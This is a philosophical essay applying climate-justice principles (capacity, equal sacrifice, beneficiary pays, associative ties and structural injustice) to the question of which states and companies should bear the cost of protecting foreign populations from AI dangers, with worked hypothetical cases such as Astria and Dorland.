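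Caney argues that we should not leave the cost of climate change to future people on the grounds that they will be richer, because prevention is cheaper than coping with the damage, and because it is wrong to knowingly let people be injured while planning to compensate them later. Both reasons apply equally to a catastrophe from AI, so they also count against governments leaving the cost to people in 2050, even if AI makes everybody much richer and those people are better able to pay than we are.

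McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, gives capacity the dominant role in sharing the costs of climate change, partly because ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility. This proxy works fairly well for climate change, since most of the countries that burned the most coal and oil are now rich, but it works badly for AI. Norway, Switzerland and Qatar are very rich and build none of the leading models, while China builds many of them with about a sixth of American income per head. A charge based on personal wealth would therefore fall much more heavily on Norwegians than on most people in China.

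### Does the principle punish success?

The capacity principle assigns responsibility without regard to how a danger arose. If Carla, who blocked the road out of spite, were as good a mason as Dev, it would be wrong to let her go home while he worked all night on the wall. Caney tries to correct this. He imagines two equally wealthy people, one of whom owes her wealth to excessive emissions. If we ask them to pay, both can object that taxing the wealthy slows economic growth and restricts their liberty. Only the one who came by her money justly can add that she is entitled to it. Caney concludes that those whose wealth arose unjustly should bear more of the Remainder, though he offers no formula for how much more.

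The principle also seems to penalise those who have built capacity. Suppose one village trains a fire brigade while its neighbour spends the money on a music festival. Whenever a third village catches fire, only the first can help, so it does all the work. Miller reports a similar complaint from societies that feel they have earned their prosperity and don't see why economic success should cost them more per head.

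Britain could make the same objection about AI. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, whose staff test leading models for dangerous abilities. If every government could demand their help for free, other states would have less reason to train their own testers, and Britain would have less reason to keep funding its own. But this is mainly an objection to making Britain pay. The fire brigade should put out the fire and then ask the festival-goers to share the cost of the engine. Likewise, Britain could have a duty to test a dangerous model for Ghana, while rich states without such an institute paid for the work.

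The objection that a duty to help penalises achievement is much weaker when the capacity to help came from the risky activity itself. A company that has built a dangerous model often employs the people best able to find its flaws, and it has income from selling the model. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some critical safety measures may require advanced AI, so a state might be able to protect others only because it took part in the race to develop it. Such a state has little ground to complain, much like a village that became good at fighting fires because its fireworks factory kept setting the neighbours' fields alight.

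Only some of a state's capacity comes from imposing such risks on people who hadn't agreed to them, however. The United States was rich long before OpenAI existed, and many AI products are harmless. Americans could still object if they had to pay for damage caused by a Chinese model merely because they had earned more from farming and films. They couldn't make the same objection to using the profits and expertise that their companies gained by endangering people without their agreement.

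A state's duty to use the capacity it has does not entitle it to acquire more by creating new dangers. So the principle does not support a government that claims it must build even more powerful AI to protect the world.

### Four kinds of capacity

Legal control of developers is the most direct form of capacity over AI, since it can be used to stop a training run and money can't. As of late 2026, the United States has legal control over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China has it over DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Either government could require a safety test or delay a release. China already has rules on labelling AI-generated content and assessing its safety, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, which China hosts.

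Other states have weaker legal powers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. The European Union can fine developers that sell general-purpose models there up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its AI Act. A company in California has good reason to avoid such a fine, but it could also withdraw from the European market, and the fine might not deter it from running a dangerous test at home.

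Other states also share control of the chip supply. Besides the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, AI developers depend on fast memory from South Korea and on materials and equipment from Japan. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and the US government claims the power to block sales of many foreign chips made with American technology. Chip restrictions work slowly, however. They might delay a project planned for 2028, but they can't stop one that runs on chips the developer already has. They can hold back medical research along with reckless projects.

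Technical expertise is concentrated in AI companies, mainly in the United States, China and Britain. Among governments, Britain has unusual expertise because of its AI Security Institute. But a state that can detect a danger may be unable to remove it. If British testers found that an American model could help amateurs make a virus, they could warn the company and the US government, but they couldn't stop the company from releasing the model in America.

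Money is the most widely held of the four. Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund is worth about 2 trillion dollars, could pay for disease monitoring or safer hospital computers abroad without much hardship, and so could Japan, Germany and the Gulf monarchies. Caney would extend the duty to rich companies and individuals because they can also pay. He also expects poor people to avoid high emissions when they can do so without great sacrifice. By the same reasoning, Ghana should install free security updates on its hospital computers.

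The United States is strong in all four kinds of capacity, and China in all but advanced chips. This supports the warning by Blomquist and colleagues that cooperation on AI safety must not make the leading states less accountable, because those states have disproportionate power to ensure safety. A state with less capacity has a smaller duty. Nobody can blame Norway for failing to halt an American training run, but Ghana could fairly ask Norway for help with disease monitoring.

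A state that refuses to reduce the danger can still have the power to do so, as the United States did when President Trump rejected a slowdown. A state also can't escape the duty by giving up its capacity. A lifeguard who gets drunk on duty can't save anyone, but we still hold him responsible if a swimmer drowns. Likewise, a government that dismissed its AI testers to save money couldn't use the lack of testers as an excuse.

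### Miller's principle of equal sacrifice

When many states could pay, they need a way to divide the cost. Miller proposes a principle of equal sacrifice for reducing greenhouse gases. He exempts countries whose economies are too undeveloped to lift everyone above the poverty line. The other countries share the cost equally per head. He measures each country's cost by the economic growth it would lose if it cut emissions in the cheapest way. A country that can cheaply replace coal with wind power would therefore have to cut emissions more to make the same sacrifice.

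Suppose that protecting exposed states from AI costs 60 billion dollars a year, and that the non-exempt countries have 3 billion people, 1.4 billion of them in China. An equal split would be 20 dollars per person, so China would owe 28 billion dollars, the United States 6.8 billion and Denmark 120 million. If the cost were split in proportion to national income instead, the United States would owe about 20 billion and China about 13 billion.

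Miller defends equal amounts by arguing that modest cuts in future growth matter little to people comfortably above the poverty line. He cites studies that find little connection between a society's average income and its happiness beyond a certain point, and suggests that countries just above the line could pay less. But 20 dollars is about six times as large a share of the average income in China as in the United States. Miller sums up his approach with the old slogan "From each according to his abilities", so it is odd that it would charge China four times as much as a richer country with more advanced AI.

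It is also hard to decide what counts as a sacrifice. A factory owner who stops poisoning a river hasn't made a donation to the village downstream. Similarly, if the United States requires its companies to test their systems properly, and this delays 7 billion dollars of income, the delay doesn't show that it has paid its share and owes Peru nothing more. For climate change, Miller suggests separating the two kinds of cost. The heaviest recent emitters would pay the most towards repairing the damage from their emissions, and equal sacrifice would apply only to future cuts.

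Each AI-producing state should first bear the cost of making its own companies' systems reasonably safe. States could then share the costs that no particular state has a duty to cover, on the principle of equal sacrifice, adjusted for income.

### Must willing states do the work of those that refuse?

Even if states agreed on a fair division, some might not do their part. Miller considers three policies for the rest: they could do more than their share to make up the shortfall, do only as much as other states do on average, or do exactly their share. He rejects the average because states would keep lowering their efforts to match one another, and because a state that does less than its fair share is still wrongfully harming people. He also rejects making up the shortfall in most cases, because it is unfair to states that have done their part and gives the others a reason to do even less.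 He concludes that each state should do its full share and no more, although he allows an exception if disaster is close.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that the extra work is unfair but blames the people who leave it to others. A man and a woman stand by a pond where two children are drowning, and each adult could easily save one. If the man does nothing, the woman must save both children if she can. He has then wronged both the child he should have rescued and the woman who had to do his share.

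After a migrant boat sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300 people, the Italian navy ran a search and rescue programme called Mare Nostrum, which saved well over 100,000 people in a year. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to help pay for it, but critics said the EU operation that replaced it put border control ahead of rescue. Finley's argument implies that Italy was right to save people even when it was doing more than its share, and that governments that left it to do so wronged both Italy and the migrants.

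Finley also answers an excuse that governments could easily make. In Finley's example, six children are drowning, and each of three swimmers could save two easily or three at most. One swimmer saves three while the other two watch. Each of the two says that if he alone had joined in, the first swimmer would still have needed to save three, so he added nothing to her burden. Finley replies that both contributed to her burden, just as everyone who votes for a winning candidate contributes to the victory, even if one vote fewer would have made no difference.

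Finley's view is more convincing than Miller's when lives are at stake. If the United States refuses to help protect Peruvian hospitals, either Denmark pays more than its share or patients in Peru go without protection. Denmark can bear the unfairness more easily than the patients can, at least while the extra cost is moderate. Denmark should then be able to claim the extra money back from the United States, which would also reduce the bad incentive that worries Miller.

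However, willing states can't always make up for unwilling ones when the danger comes from AI. If the United States emits a tonne of carbon dioxide too much, Denmark can emit a tonne less and the atmosphere will be the same. But if an American company skips its safety tests, Denmark can't compensate by testing Danish software more thoroughly. It can only help other countries defend themselves. So when the state that controls a developer refuses to act, other states may be unable to act in its place.

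Miller also thinks it is wrong in principle for a state to make its own efforts depend on those of others, as the United States did in 2008 when it offered to accept binding limits on emissions only if China and India did too. But he allows that a government may sometimes be justified in bluffing, or in cutting emissions part of the way and waiting for others to respond. The United States or China could use the second tactic with AI by adding two weeks of safety testing and inviting the other to match it, at little risk to its own position. If the other refused, the first would still owe people abroad whatever tests it could carry out without exposing itself to a serious threat.

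### Common but differentiated responsibilities

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the environment. The climate convention they signed there added "respective capabilities", putting contribution and capacity into a single phrase. Pendleton and Retallack, in *Fairness in Global Climate Change Finance*, summarise the convention's approach as "responsibility and capability".

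The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" can mean that rich countries should do more because they have done more damage (the causal reading) or because they have more money and technology (the capacity reading). The Rio declaration mentions both reasons. The United States said at the time that the principle reflected the special leadership role that rich countries have because of their wealth, expertise and capabilities, and that the United States accepted no liability. It was therefore willing to accept a version of the capacity reading but not the causal one. The capacity reading lets a state present its payments as help rather than as a debt owed for damage it did.

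The phrase entered the debate about AI diplomacy in July 2026, as governments prepared to meet in Geneva for the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Lean reports that two coalitions of civil-society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for common but differentiated responsibilities in AI. They wanted rich countries to support locally led AI in poorer ones and proposed a global facility to give researchers there access to computing power.

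The coalitions' reasons are partly causal. They argue that the AI industry exploits the labour, minerals, energy and water of developing countries, and that an unequal world economy holds back their digital development. These are reasons to share the technology and repair that exploitation, but they don't establish who should protect people from rogue agents or engineered viruses. On the causal reading, responsibility for those dangers would depend on who builds and releases the systems that pose them.

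The World Internet Conference comes closer to the capacity reading. Its report lists differences in countries' development and ability to govern AI as obstacles to cooperation, and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, with clear responsibilities and equal opportunities for all countries to develop and use AI.

China would gain if governments copied the climate arrangements for AI. The convention required the countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, to finance climate action in poorer ones. China, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were not on that list. With AI, China would owe a good deal on the causal reading, as one of the two largest producers, and on the capacity reading, because of its expertise and its control over its companies. Neither reading justifies grouping it with Kenya. Norway and Qatar would owe a substantial amount on the capacity reading but almost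 nothing on the causal one. Governments using the phrase in an AI agreement would therefore have to decide which reading they meant. They would also need to revise the list of paying states every few years, because a country with no leading developer today could have one by 2030.

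## Does benefiting from AI make a state responsible for its dangers?

Norway builds none of the leading AI models, but at the end of 2024 its sovereign wealth fund owned a little over 1% of Nvidia. The fund earned a record 2.5 trillion kroner that year, about 220 billion dollars, much of it from American technology shares. The beneficiary pays principle holds that those who gained from what caused a harm or danger should bear costs because they gained. The source of Norway's money therefore matters under this principle, whereas under the capacity principle Norway would owe the same if all its money came from oil.

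### Keeping the fruits of a wrong

Miller's 2001 list of connections didn't include benefit. Butt argued for adding it in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, using a story about four farmers on an island who each need 200 kilos of an edible root a year. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others take it easy and grow 200 each. One of these three secretly tries to divert the underground river towards her own land, but she accidentally sends all the water to a neighbour, who harvests 400 kilos. The culprit harvests nothing and kills herself. The fourth farmer also has no crop and will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos.

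The hard worker has the most to spare, so the capacity principle would require her to compensate the victim. Butt thinks the lucky neighbour should do so instead, because she has an extra 200 kilos only because of what ruined the victim. His main argument is that we can't sincerely condemn an act and then refuse to undo its effects because they suit us.

David Hume would have objected that the neighbour never asked for the water. When a contractor repaired Hume's house without his consent and billed him, Hume protested that tradesmen could then mend any house in Edinburgh and charge the owner. Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, replies that even someone who receives a benefit involuntarily chooses whether to keep it. In his example, your neighbour pays a gardener 1,000 pounds to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, but an enemy of hers switches the instructions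 and the gardener cuts yours instead. You had meant to order the same peacock at the same price but forgot to post the letter. Butt thinks you should give her the money, though he admits that audiences disagree sharply about the case.

Butt limits the duty to what the benefit is worth to the person who received it, so that fulfilling the duty never leaves them worse off than if the wrong had never happened. You would owe less for the peacock if you had wanted it less. If a new driveway cost 500 pounds but you would have paid only 200 for it, you owe at most 200. This limit answers most of Hume's worry. It is hard for a court to discover what a peacock is worth to you, but Butt thinks it is easier to judge whether a whole country has gained, for example by looking at its income or life expectancy.

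Some benefits are also hard to give back. Mintz-Woo reports the objection that people can't fairly be said to keep a benefit voluntarily when it affects every part of their lives. That objection would apply to a student in Oslo who learned mathematics from a chatbot, but not to the Norwegian fund, which chose its shares and can sell them.

### Does there have to be a wrong?

Benefiting from somebody's misfortune isn't enough to create a duty. A glazier who earns more after a hailstorm, for example, doesn't owe his wages to the people whose windows broke. In *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, Huseby (2015) rejects the beneficiary pays principle both for climate change and in general.

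Butt's main argument avoids the problem because it applies only when somebody has done wrong. Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, wanted a version that also covered the innocent emissions of early industry. Heyward (2021) explains in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?* that Page distinguished wrongful enrichment, where someone is to blame, from unjust enrichment, where nobody need be. If a customer pays money into your account by mistake, you have to return it even though neither of you meant any harm. Page argued that industrial states had likewise trespassed by accident on an atmosphere that belongs to everyone, and that they should give up their gains until they have repaired the harm or have no gains left, unless this would cause great hardship or threaten just institutions. In a later paper, Page rests the moral case on wrongful enrichment instead,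 and doubts that either version would succeed as a legal claim.

Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, defend duties without blame using an example of two fishing villages. For years, the upstream village has caught more fish than it needs and stored the surplus in the snow. Neither village could have known that the fish might run out. When they do, the downstream village goes hungry. Surely the upstream villagers should share their store, and if they had given it to their descendants or a neighbouring town, the recipients should share it too. The upstream village has the fish that the other lacks, whereas the glazier didn't take anyone's windows.

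An AI company can profit with or without wronging people abroad. If it earns money from a well-tested translation service, it takes nothing from people in Peru. But if it saves 200 million dollars by releasing a dangerous model without testing it, it does so by exposing them to a serious risk they haven't agreed to, which is wrong. Whoever receives that money is keeping the proceeds of a wrong, even if they had no say in the decision.

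A state might claim it was justified in building a dangerous system, perhaps to stop a more reckless rival from building one first. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021) argues that when someone permissibly infringes a person's rights, those who benefit have a special duty to compensate the victim. The chapter bases this duty on a duty to relieve harm rather than on the beneficiary pays principle. If the argument is right, citizens who were safer because their government won the race would owe something to the foreigners it endangered.

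### Does the principle do any work of its own?

Caney didn't accept benefit as a separate ground for climate duties, but he did use it to limit how much an ignorant polluter should pay. A polluter who couldn't have known about the damage owes no more than he gained from polluting. The river polluter who innocently earned 5 million dollars would therefore owe only 5 million of the 50 million dollar clean-up.

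Heyward thinks capacity should set the limit instead. Someone who accidentally hurts a stranger and cares about having done so would ask what she could reasonably do for him, without first checking whether she had made a profit. This seems right, since Caney's rule would excuse a rich factory that earned nothing from polluting, and the fishermen downstream would get no help from it.

The philosopher Christian Baatz would have beneficiaries cover the costs that remain when the polluters are dead or too poor to pay. Heyward asks why the beneficiaries should wait, since if they have no right to the money, they should give it up now, whether or not the polluters have paid. The answer depends on what the duty is for. If the beneficiary's fault is holding money that isn't hers, there is no reason to wait. But if the aim is to make up the victim's loss, the wrongdoer should pay first, and the beneficiary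 can keep the money once the wrongdoer has paid for the damage.

Heyward concludes that benefit must either rank equally with contribution or be unnecessary. Benefit adds little in the case of the United States and China, which built AI and have also gained the most from building it. It matters more for a country such as Norway, which could owe something because of its Nvidia shares even though it has built no dangerous system. If the developers and their home states don't pay for the protection people need, Norway can't say that those people have no claim on its gains.

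Critics sometimes say that luck explains such cases just as well. On this view, Norway should help Peru because it was luckier, just as it should help people in any other kind of undeserved trouble. Barry and Kirby reply with the example of a law firm whose senior partners hold women back. They argue that men who were promoted because of this, without knowing it, should use their gains to help those women in particular, not just anyone who has had bad luck. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* points out that one could agree that the men should give up their gains without agreeing that they owe them to the women.

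The further step is easier to justify with the law firm than with AI. The men have jobs that the women should have had, but Peru would not otherwise have received Norway's dividends. So Norway has a stronger reason to give up gains from a reckless project than Peru has to demand them for itself. Using the money to protect people from that project would still be the most natural way to undo the wrong.

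Heyward argues that only the beneficiary pays principle can justify making people pay for what they gain from climate change itself rather than from burning fuel, such as a farmer whose cold fields become fertile. With AI, the equivalent would be a security company that gets more business because criminals are using AI to attack hospitals. But Mintz-Woo warns that taking the profits of firms that help people cope with climate change would discourage them from helping. A government should therefore let the security company keep its ordinary profits, unless the company had something to do with the attacks.

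### Who has gained so far?

The clearest gains in AI-producing states have gone to the companies that sell equipment. In the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia made a net profit of about $73 billion and recorded about $11 billion in income tax, according to its audited accounts. Nearly nine-tenths of its sales were to data centres.

AI developers can enrich people without making a profit. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to press reports that September based on unaudited documents prepared for investors. Yet in October 2025, its current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A government that looked only at OpenAI's profits would miss the employees' gains from the sale, which it could tax.

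Suppliers and investors abroad have gained too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, reported an audited net profit of about 36 billion dollars for 2024. Its managers estimated, without an audit, that AI chips brought in around 15% of revenue. Foreign investors own more than 70% of TSMC, so much of that profit doesn't belong to people in Taiwan. The sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar both invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and their gains are estimates until they sell.

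Users' gains don't appear in any company's accounts. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion more to American users in 2024 than they had paid for it, though people may not know what they would really accept. People in exposed states gain too. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 clinic visits in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, carried out the study with the company that runs them.

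It would be hopeless to trace all these gains to particular dangers. As Mintz-Woo says of oil profits, the money passes from companies to shareholders and janitors, and then to the shops where they spend it. Butt's principle is more practical if it covers only large gains that are fairly directly connected to the danger. It could then apply to a fund that owns a tenth of a reckless developer, but not to a sandwich shop near the developer's office.

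### Compared with what?

Even a direct gain has to be measured against what the state would have had otherwise. If Nvidia had never existed, Norway's fund would have bought other shares, so its gain from Nvidia is smaller than the rise in the share price. Caney raised a deeper problem about climate change in 2006. Without industrialisation, different people would have met and had children, so nobody alive today would have been born, and industrialisation can't have made them better off. This problem mostly doesn't apply to AI, because almost everyone alive today was born before companies built the leading systems.

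Barry and Kirby discuss a case in which the comparison seems to give the wrong answer. Some white businesses in South Africa said they would have done better without apartheid. Even if that was true, they had profited from the regime and should have done something for its victims. Barry and Kirby suggest that people can benefit by being put in a good position, even if they would otherwise have been in a better one.

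That may show who has benefited, but not by how much, and a duty limited to the gain needs a figure. Butt proposes comparing what happened with what would have happened if everyone had acted justly. For AI, this means comparing the world as it is with one in which developers took proper care, not with one without AI. The choice between these comparisons matters a great deal when an exposed state has also gained from AI.

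### When the exposed state gains too

Suppose AI brings Astria 100 billion dollars a year in profits, wages and taxes. Dorland, which has no AI developer, gains 10 billion from using Astria's systems, after paying for them. But it also bears an expected loss of 15 billion from the danger they create. Dorland asks for 15 billion in compensation. Astria replies that Dorland would lose the 10 billion if there were no AI, so its net loss is 5 billion. If Dorland gained 16 billion from AI, Astria would say it owed Dorland nothing.

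Astria has a point, because people in Dorland chose to use the systems and wouldn't want to lose them. But if a baker's van knocks down a customer's fence, he owes her the full cost of repairing it, however much she enjoys his bread. She has already paid for the bread, and he could have baked it without hitting the fence.

*Compensating beneficiaries* (Eggert, 2024) makes a similar argument about military rescues that injure innocent people. Eggert argues that the injured can have a claim to compensation even if the rescue left them better off overall or saved their lives. To work out who owes them what, we sometimes have to ask what people ought to have done, rather than what would have happened without the rescue.

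Astria ought to have tested its systems properly. Suppose this would have cost it 6 billion dollars a year and delayed some useful products, but would have removed most of the danger:

| Billion dollars a year | Astria's gain | Dorland's gain from use | Dorland's expected loss | Dorland's balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without proper testing | 100 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| With proper testing | 94 | 9 | 3 | +6 |

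Dorland is 11 billion dollars worse off than it should be, so its claim is for at least 11 billion. Astria can deduct the 1 billion that Dorland gained from getting the products sooner, because Astria couldn't have both tested them properly and supplied them that early. It can't deduct the other 9 billion that Dorland gained, because Dorland would have had that anyway.

That leaves the 3 billion of expected loss that testing can't remove. If the people who bear this danger also share in the 9 billion, and their government accepted the bargain when it could have refused, Astria may owe them nothing more. But the gains might go to office workers in the capital while the danger falls on patients in rural hospitals who never use AI. In that case, nothing should be deducted from the patients' claim, which is for the whole 15 billion, because they don't share in the gains.

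If careful AI development would leave everyone in Dorland better off, Dorland's gains weaken its case for demanding that Astria shut down its AI industry altogether, but Dorland can still demand that Astria develop AI carefully.

### Is the duty capped at the gain?

If we measure Dorland's loss against a world with proper testing, we should measure Astria's gain in the same way. Astria gained only 6 billion dollars by skipping the tests, since it would have earned the other 94 billion anyway. It therefore owes Dorland 6 billion under the beneficiary pays principle. Only the contribution principle can explain why it owes the remaining 5 billion.

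The gap grows with the number of exposed states. If ten countries were in Dorland's position, Astria's gain from skipping the tests would still be 6 billion dollars, but their claims would total 110 billion, which even the whole 100 billion wouldn't cover.

Capping what an investor owes at the amount it gained makes sense if the investor did nothing wrong. If a Norwegian fund made 500 million dollars because Astria's companies skipped their tests, it would be unfair to charge the fund more than that. But it makes no sense to cap what Astria owes for its own conduct, because a wrongdoer can owe a remedy without having gained anything, as Carla owed the old man a wall after blocking the main road out of spite.

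An innocent beneficiary can also lose the protection of the cap. Butt argues that someone who knows that a gain came from injustice, and that nobody else is likely to help the victim, wrongs the victim by keeping the gain. She may then owe more than she did at first. For example, a fund that learned in January that its profits came from a reckless project, and was still ignoring requests for help in December, would no longer be an innocent beneficiary.

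### Gains that may never come

Much of what states hope to gain from AI lies in the future. Suppose Astria has earned nothing so far but has a 1 in 10 chance of earning 1,000 billion dollars, an expected gain of 100 billion. Dorland's expected loss already gives it a claim, because it needs protection before the disaster. It might seem fair to treat Astria's expected gain the same way.

But the duty to give up a gain depends on having something to give up. If a thief gives you a lottery ticket that he bought with stolen money, you should hand over the ticket, but you don't owe the victim a share of the jackpot before the draw. If Astria had to pay 11 billion dollars now and its industry then failed, it would be that much worse off than if it had never gained anything, which is what Butt's cap is supposed to prevent.

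Astria could promise to pay 110 billion dollars if the 1,000 billion arrives, and that promise would also have an expected value of 11 billion. But a promise to pay afterwards does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, which might also destroy the industry that was supposed to pay.

Expected profits have already made some people money, however. OpenAI's employees sold their shares for billions of dollars because buyers expected large profits later. A government that taxes such sales has gained even if the profits never arrive. Where nobody has yet received anything, Astria's duty to pay for protection must be based on the fact that it created the danger, which is true whether or not the investment succeeds.

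### Paying for danger and sharing the profits

Dorland might also ask for a share of the whole 100 billion dollars. This claim would not depend on the danger. If Astria's engineers made its systems perfectly safe, Dorland could no longer ask for money to deal with the danger, but it could still argue that AI should not make one country so much richer than the rest, or that Dorland's workers had labelled the training data for very low pay. These are arguments for benefit-sharing, the idea that fairness requires countries to share the gains.

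A state can also owe foreigners protection without owing them a share of its gains. If Astria's industry made huge losses, Astria would have nothing to share, but it would still have to protect the people it endangered.

Dorland has one argument that seems to connect them. If Astria had needed its permission to skip the tests, Dorland could have bargained for more than bare compensation. But skipping them gained Astria 6 billion dollars and cost Dorland 11 billion, so no price would have been acceptable to both, and bargaining would have led to proper testing. Dorland might then have won a share of the profits by threatening to keep Astria's products out of its market, but that would have been a bargain about trade.

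*On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that the beneficiary pays principle can be defended only as a principle of distributive justice, which concerns who should have what, and not as a way of correcting wrongs. This view is more plausible for Norway's fund than for Astria, which has a wrong of its own to correct. Norway has wronged nobody by buying shares, and the strongest reason for it to give up some of its gains may be that it has no good claim to keep them while others bear the danger.

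Governments have a practical reason to distinguish payments that share the benefits of AI from payments that reduce its dangers. Astria might offer Dorland free use of its best models, worth 11 billion dollars a year, and call the matter settled. That would share the benefits generously, but Dorland's people would be in as much danger as before unless Dorland could use the models to make its hospitals and power grid safer.

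## Do ties between peoples create duties to some foreigners rather than others?

Suppose criminals are using a Chinese AI model to attack hospitals in the Philippines and Indonesia. The United States has one team of engineers, which could stop the attacks in either country but not both. It didn't build the model and hasn't gained from the attacks, and it could help either country equally well, so contribution, benefit and capacity give it no reason to choose one over the other. But the United States ruled the Philippines from 1898 to 1946 and has had a defence treaty with it since 1951, and more than 4 million people of Filipino descent live in America. Perhaps these ties are a reason to help the Philippines first.

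Miller uses two cases, which Brooks discusses, to explain how a tie can add to a duty. In the first, a child is missing, and anyone who can join the search has a reason to do so. In the second, the missing child is our own. We still have the reason everyone has, and our relationship with her gives us another. The extra reason doesn't make the first child matter any less, and strangers should still search for ours.

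Miller thinks most of our duties to particular people come from relationships. In his *And Who is My Neighbour?*, a friend's car breaks down and he urgently needs a lift to the airport. You would feel obliged to drive him, whereas driving a stranger would be a great favour. Miller also uses this idea against Singer. Singer's passer-by at the pond has a duty to a stranger because she is the only person there, but an appeal for famine relief reaches millions of people, any of whom could pay. When many states could deal with a danger from AI, ties might help decide which of them should act.

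### When does a tie count?

Being close-knit doesn't give the members of a gang a good reason to favour one another. Miller therefore sets three conditions, as Brooks explains, that a relationship must meet to justify such favour. One is that the relationship must be valuable in itself and not merely useful. Miller thinks nationality meets this condition because it lets people join, and help shape, a project that earlier generations began. Brooks adds that a white supremacist organisation would fail it because what its members share is wrong.

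The duties must also be integral to the relationship. Two people who never helped each other would hardly be friends, but two commuters can share a train for years without owing each other anything special. Finally, honouring the duties must not be unjust to outsiders. We may give people close to us more than we would otherwise owe them, provided we don't give anyone else less than they deserve.

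Even a tie that meets these conditions counts only when choosing between people in similar need. Brooks says it would be wrong to spend time socialising with a compatriot when a foreigner needed help we could easily give. Likewise, if the attack would kill 300 patients in Indonesia and 30 in the Philippines, the United States should send its engineers to Indonesia.

### Allies, former colonies and speakers of the same language

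A common language is a weak tie on its own. Americans share English with Jamaicans and Singaporeans as well as with many Filipinos, but that doesn't give them a common project. A shared language may matter more to capacity, since engineers can work faster in a hospital where they don't need an interpreter.

An alliance creates duties mainly because it contains a promise. Miller recalls that in 1968 the British government tried to refuse entry to Asians in Kenya who held British passports and whose own government had become hostile. By issuing the passports, Britain had committed itself to protecting the holders. But a promise creates a duty only to do what was promised. The American treaty with the Philippines concerns armed attack, so it wouldn't oblige the United States to send engineers to help against ordinary criminals.

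States can also create duties by helping one another regularly. Miller's example is the rescue teams that many countries send after earthquakes. He thinks a country with specialist teams would fail in reciprocity if it refused to take part. Even countries that never have earthquakes send help. Governments could develop a similar practice for AI emergencies. If Indonesia and the Philippines both joined, they would have equal claims to be helped.

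The colonial past gives the Philippines a stronger claim. *Associative Duties, Global Justice, and the Colonies* (2009) starts from the view that we owe full distributive justice only to people in our own political association. Philosophers usually take this to mean compatriots, but the article argues that a colony belongs to the same political association as the country that rules it. It concludes that colonial powers owed the people they ruled distributive justice, as well as reparation for the wrongs they did them, and that some of these duties outlast colonial rule.

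The colonial tie seems to fail Miller's first condition, because few people would call colonial rule valuable in itself. Yet it would be perverse if a country owed less to people it had conquered than to people who had joined it willingly. Miller's conditions work well for relationships that people value, but ruling people creates duties to them even if they hate being ruled. The Philippines may therefore have a special claim on the United States, as Indonesia may on the Netherlands. It is harder to say how much of that claim remains eighty years after independence. The claim also bears more directly on sharing the gains from AI than on protecting people from its dangers.

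If rich states divided the work by their ties, Spain could help hospitals in Peru, Portugal those in Mozambique, and Britain those in Ghana. But Bhutan was never a European colony and has traditionally avoided formal diplomatic relations with both the United States and China. Its patients need protection as much as patients elsewhere, so rich states would still have to assign a state to help countries with few ties.

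### Churches and professions

Ties also cross borders without involving governments. Brooks thinks that some professions, as well as organised religions, can pass Miller's three tests. His example is academic philosophers, who often feel closer to one another than to the universities that employ them. They also review one another's work without pay because they value the subject. Brooks doubts that working for the same company always has the necessary value, although colleagues' efforts helped to free Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing executive who went missing in Egypt during the 2011 uprising.

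Brooks doesn't apply this to AI, but computer-security researchers are a plausible example. Many share discoveries across borders and help repair software they don't own. If a researcher in California found that a model could break into a program used by hospitals in Ghana, she would have a professional reason to warn the people who maintain it there, whatever the relations between their governments.

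Such a tie covers only some of a person's needs. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, borrows an example from the philosopher Sarah Stroud. A member of a quintet might be justified in buying the group's impoverished cellist a new bow with money he would otherwise give to famine relief. But the quintet gives him no special reason to pay for things she needs outside it. By the same reasoning, the researcher may owe her colleagues in Ghana a warning and some technical advice, but she doesn't owe them a hospital.

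### Taking part without being to blame

People can also affect one another through trade without meeting. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argued that this is enough to create obligations of justice, even between people who share no government or identity. Her main example was the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among factories, and some of it went to people sewing at home. Workers in this industry often put in 10 to 16 hours a day for very low pay. A factory owner could say that he would lose his orders if he paid them more, and the firms above him were under pressure too.

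Young called this a structural injustice, because it results from many people pursuing their own aims under accepted rules. She still blamed factory managers who broke the law. But punishing them doesn't relieve the retailers and customers of responsibility, and another factory may soon open under the same conditions. Under her social connection model, everyone who takes part in the process shares a duty to change it, even if they are not to blame. They can fulfil this duty only by acting together, for example by campaigning for labour standards that bind every factory.

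Young died in 2006, but her model fits part of the AI industry well. Developers need people to label the examples that models learn from. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through an outsourcing company, for take-home pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sahebi and Formosa describe low wages and trauma among AI workers as a wider problem. On Young's account, the developers, their customers and the governments involved would share a duty to improve these conditions. They also have a tie to a mining village in Congo, though a looser one, because its metals also go into phones and cars.

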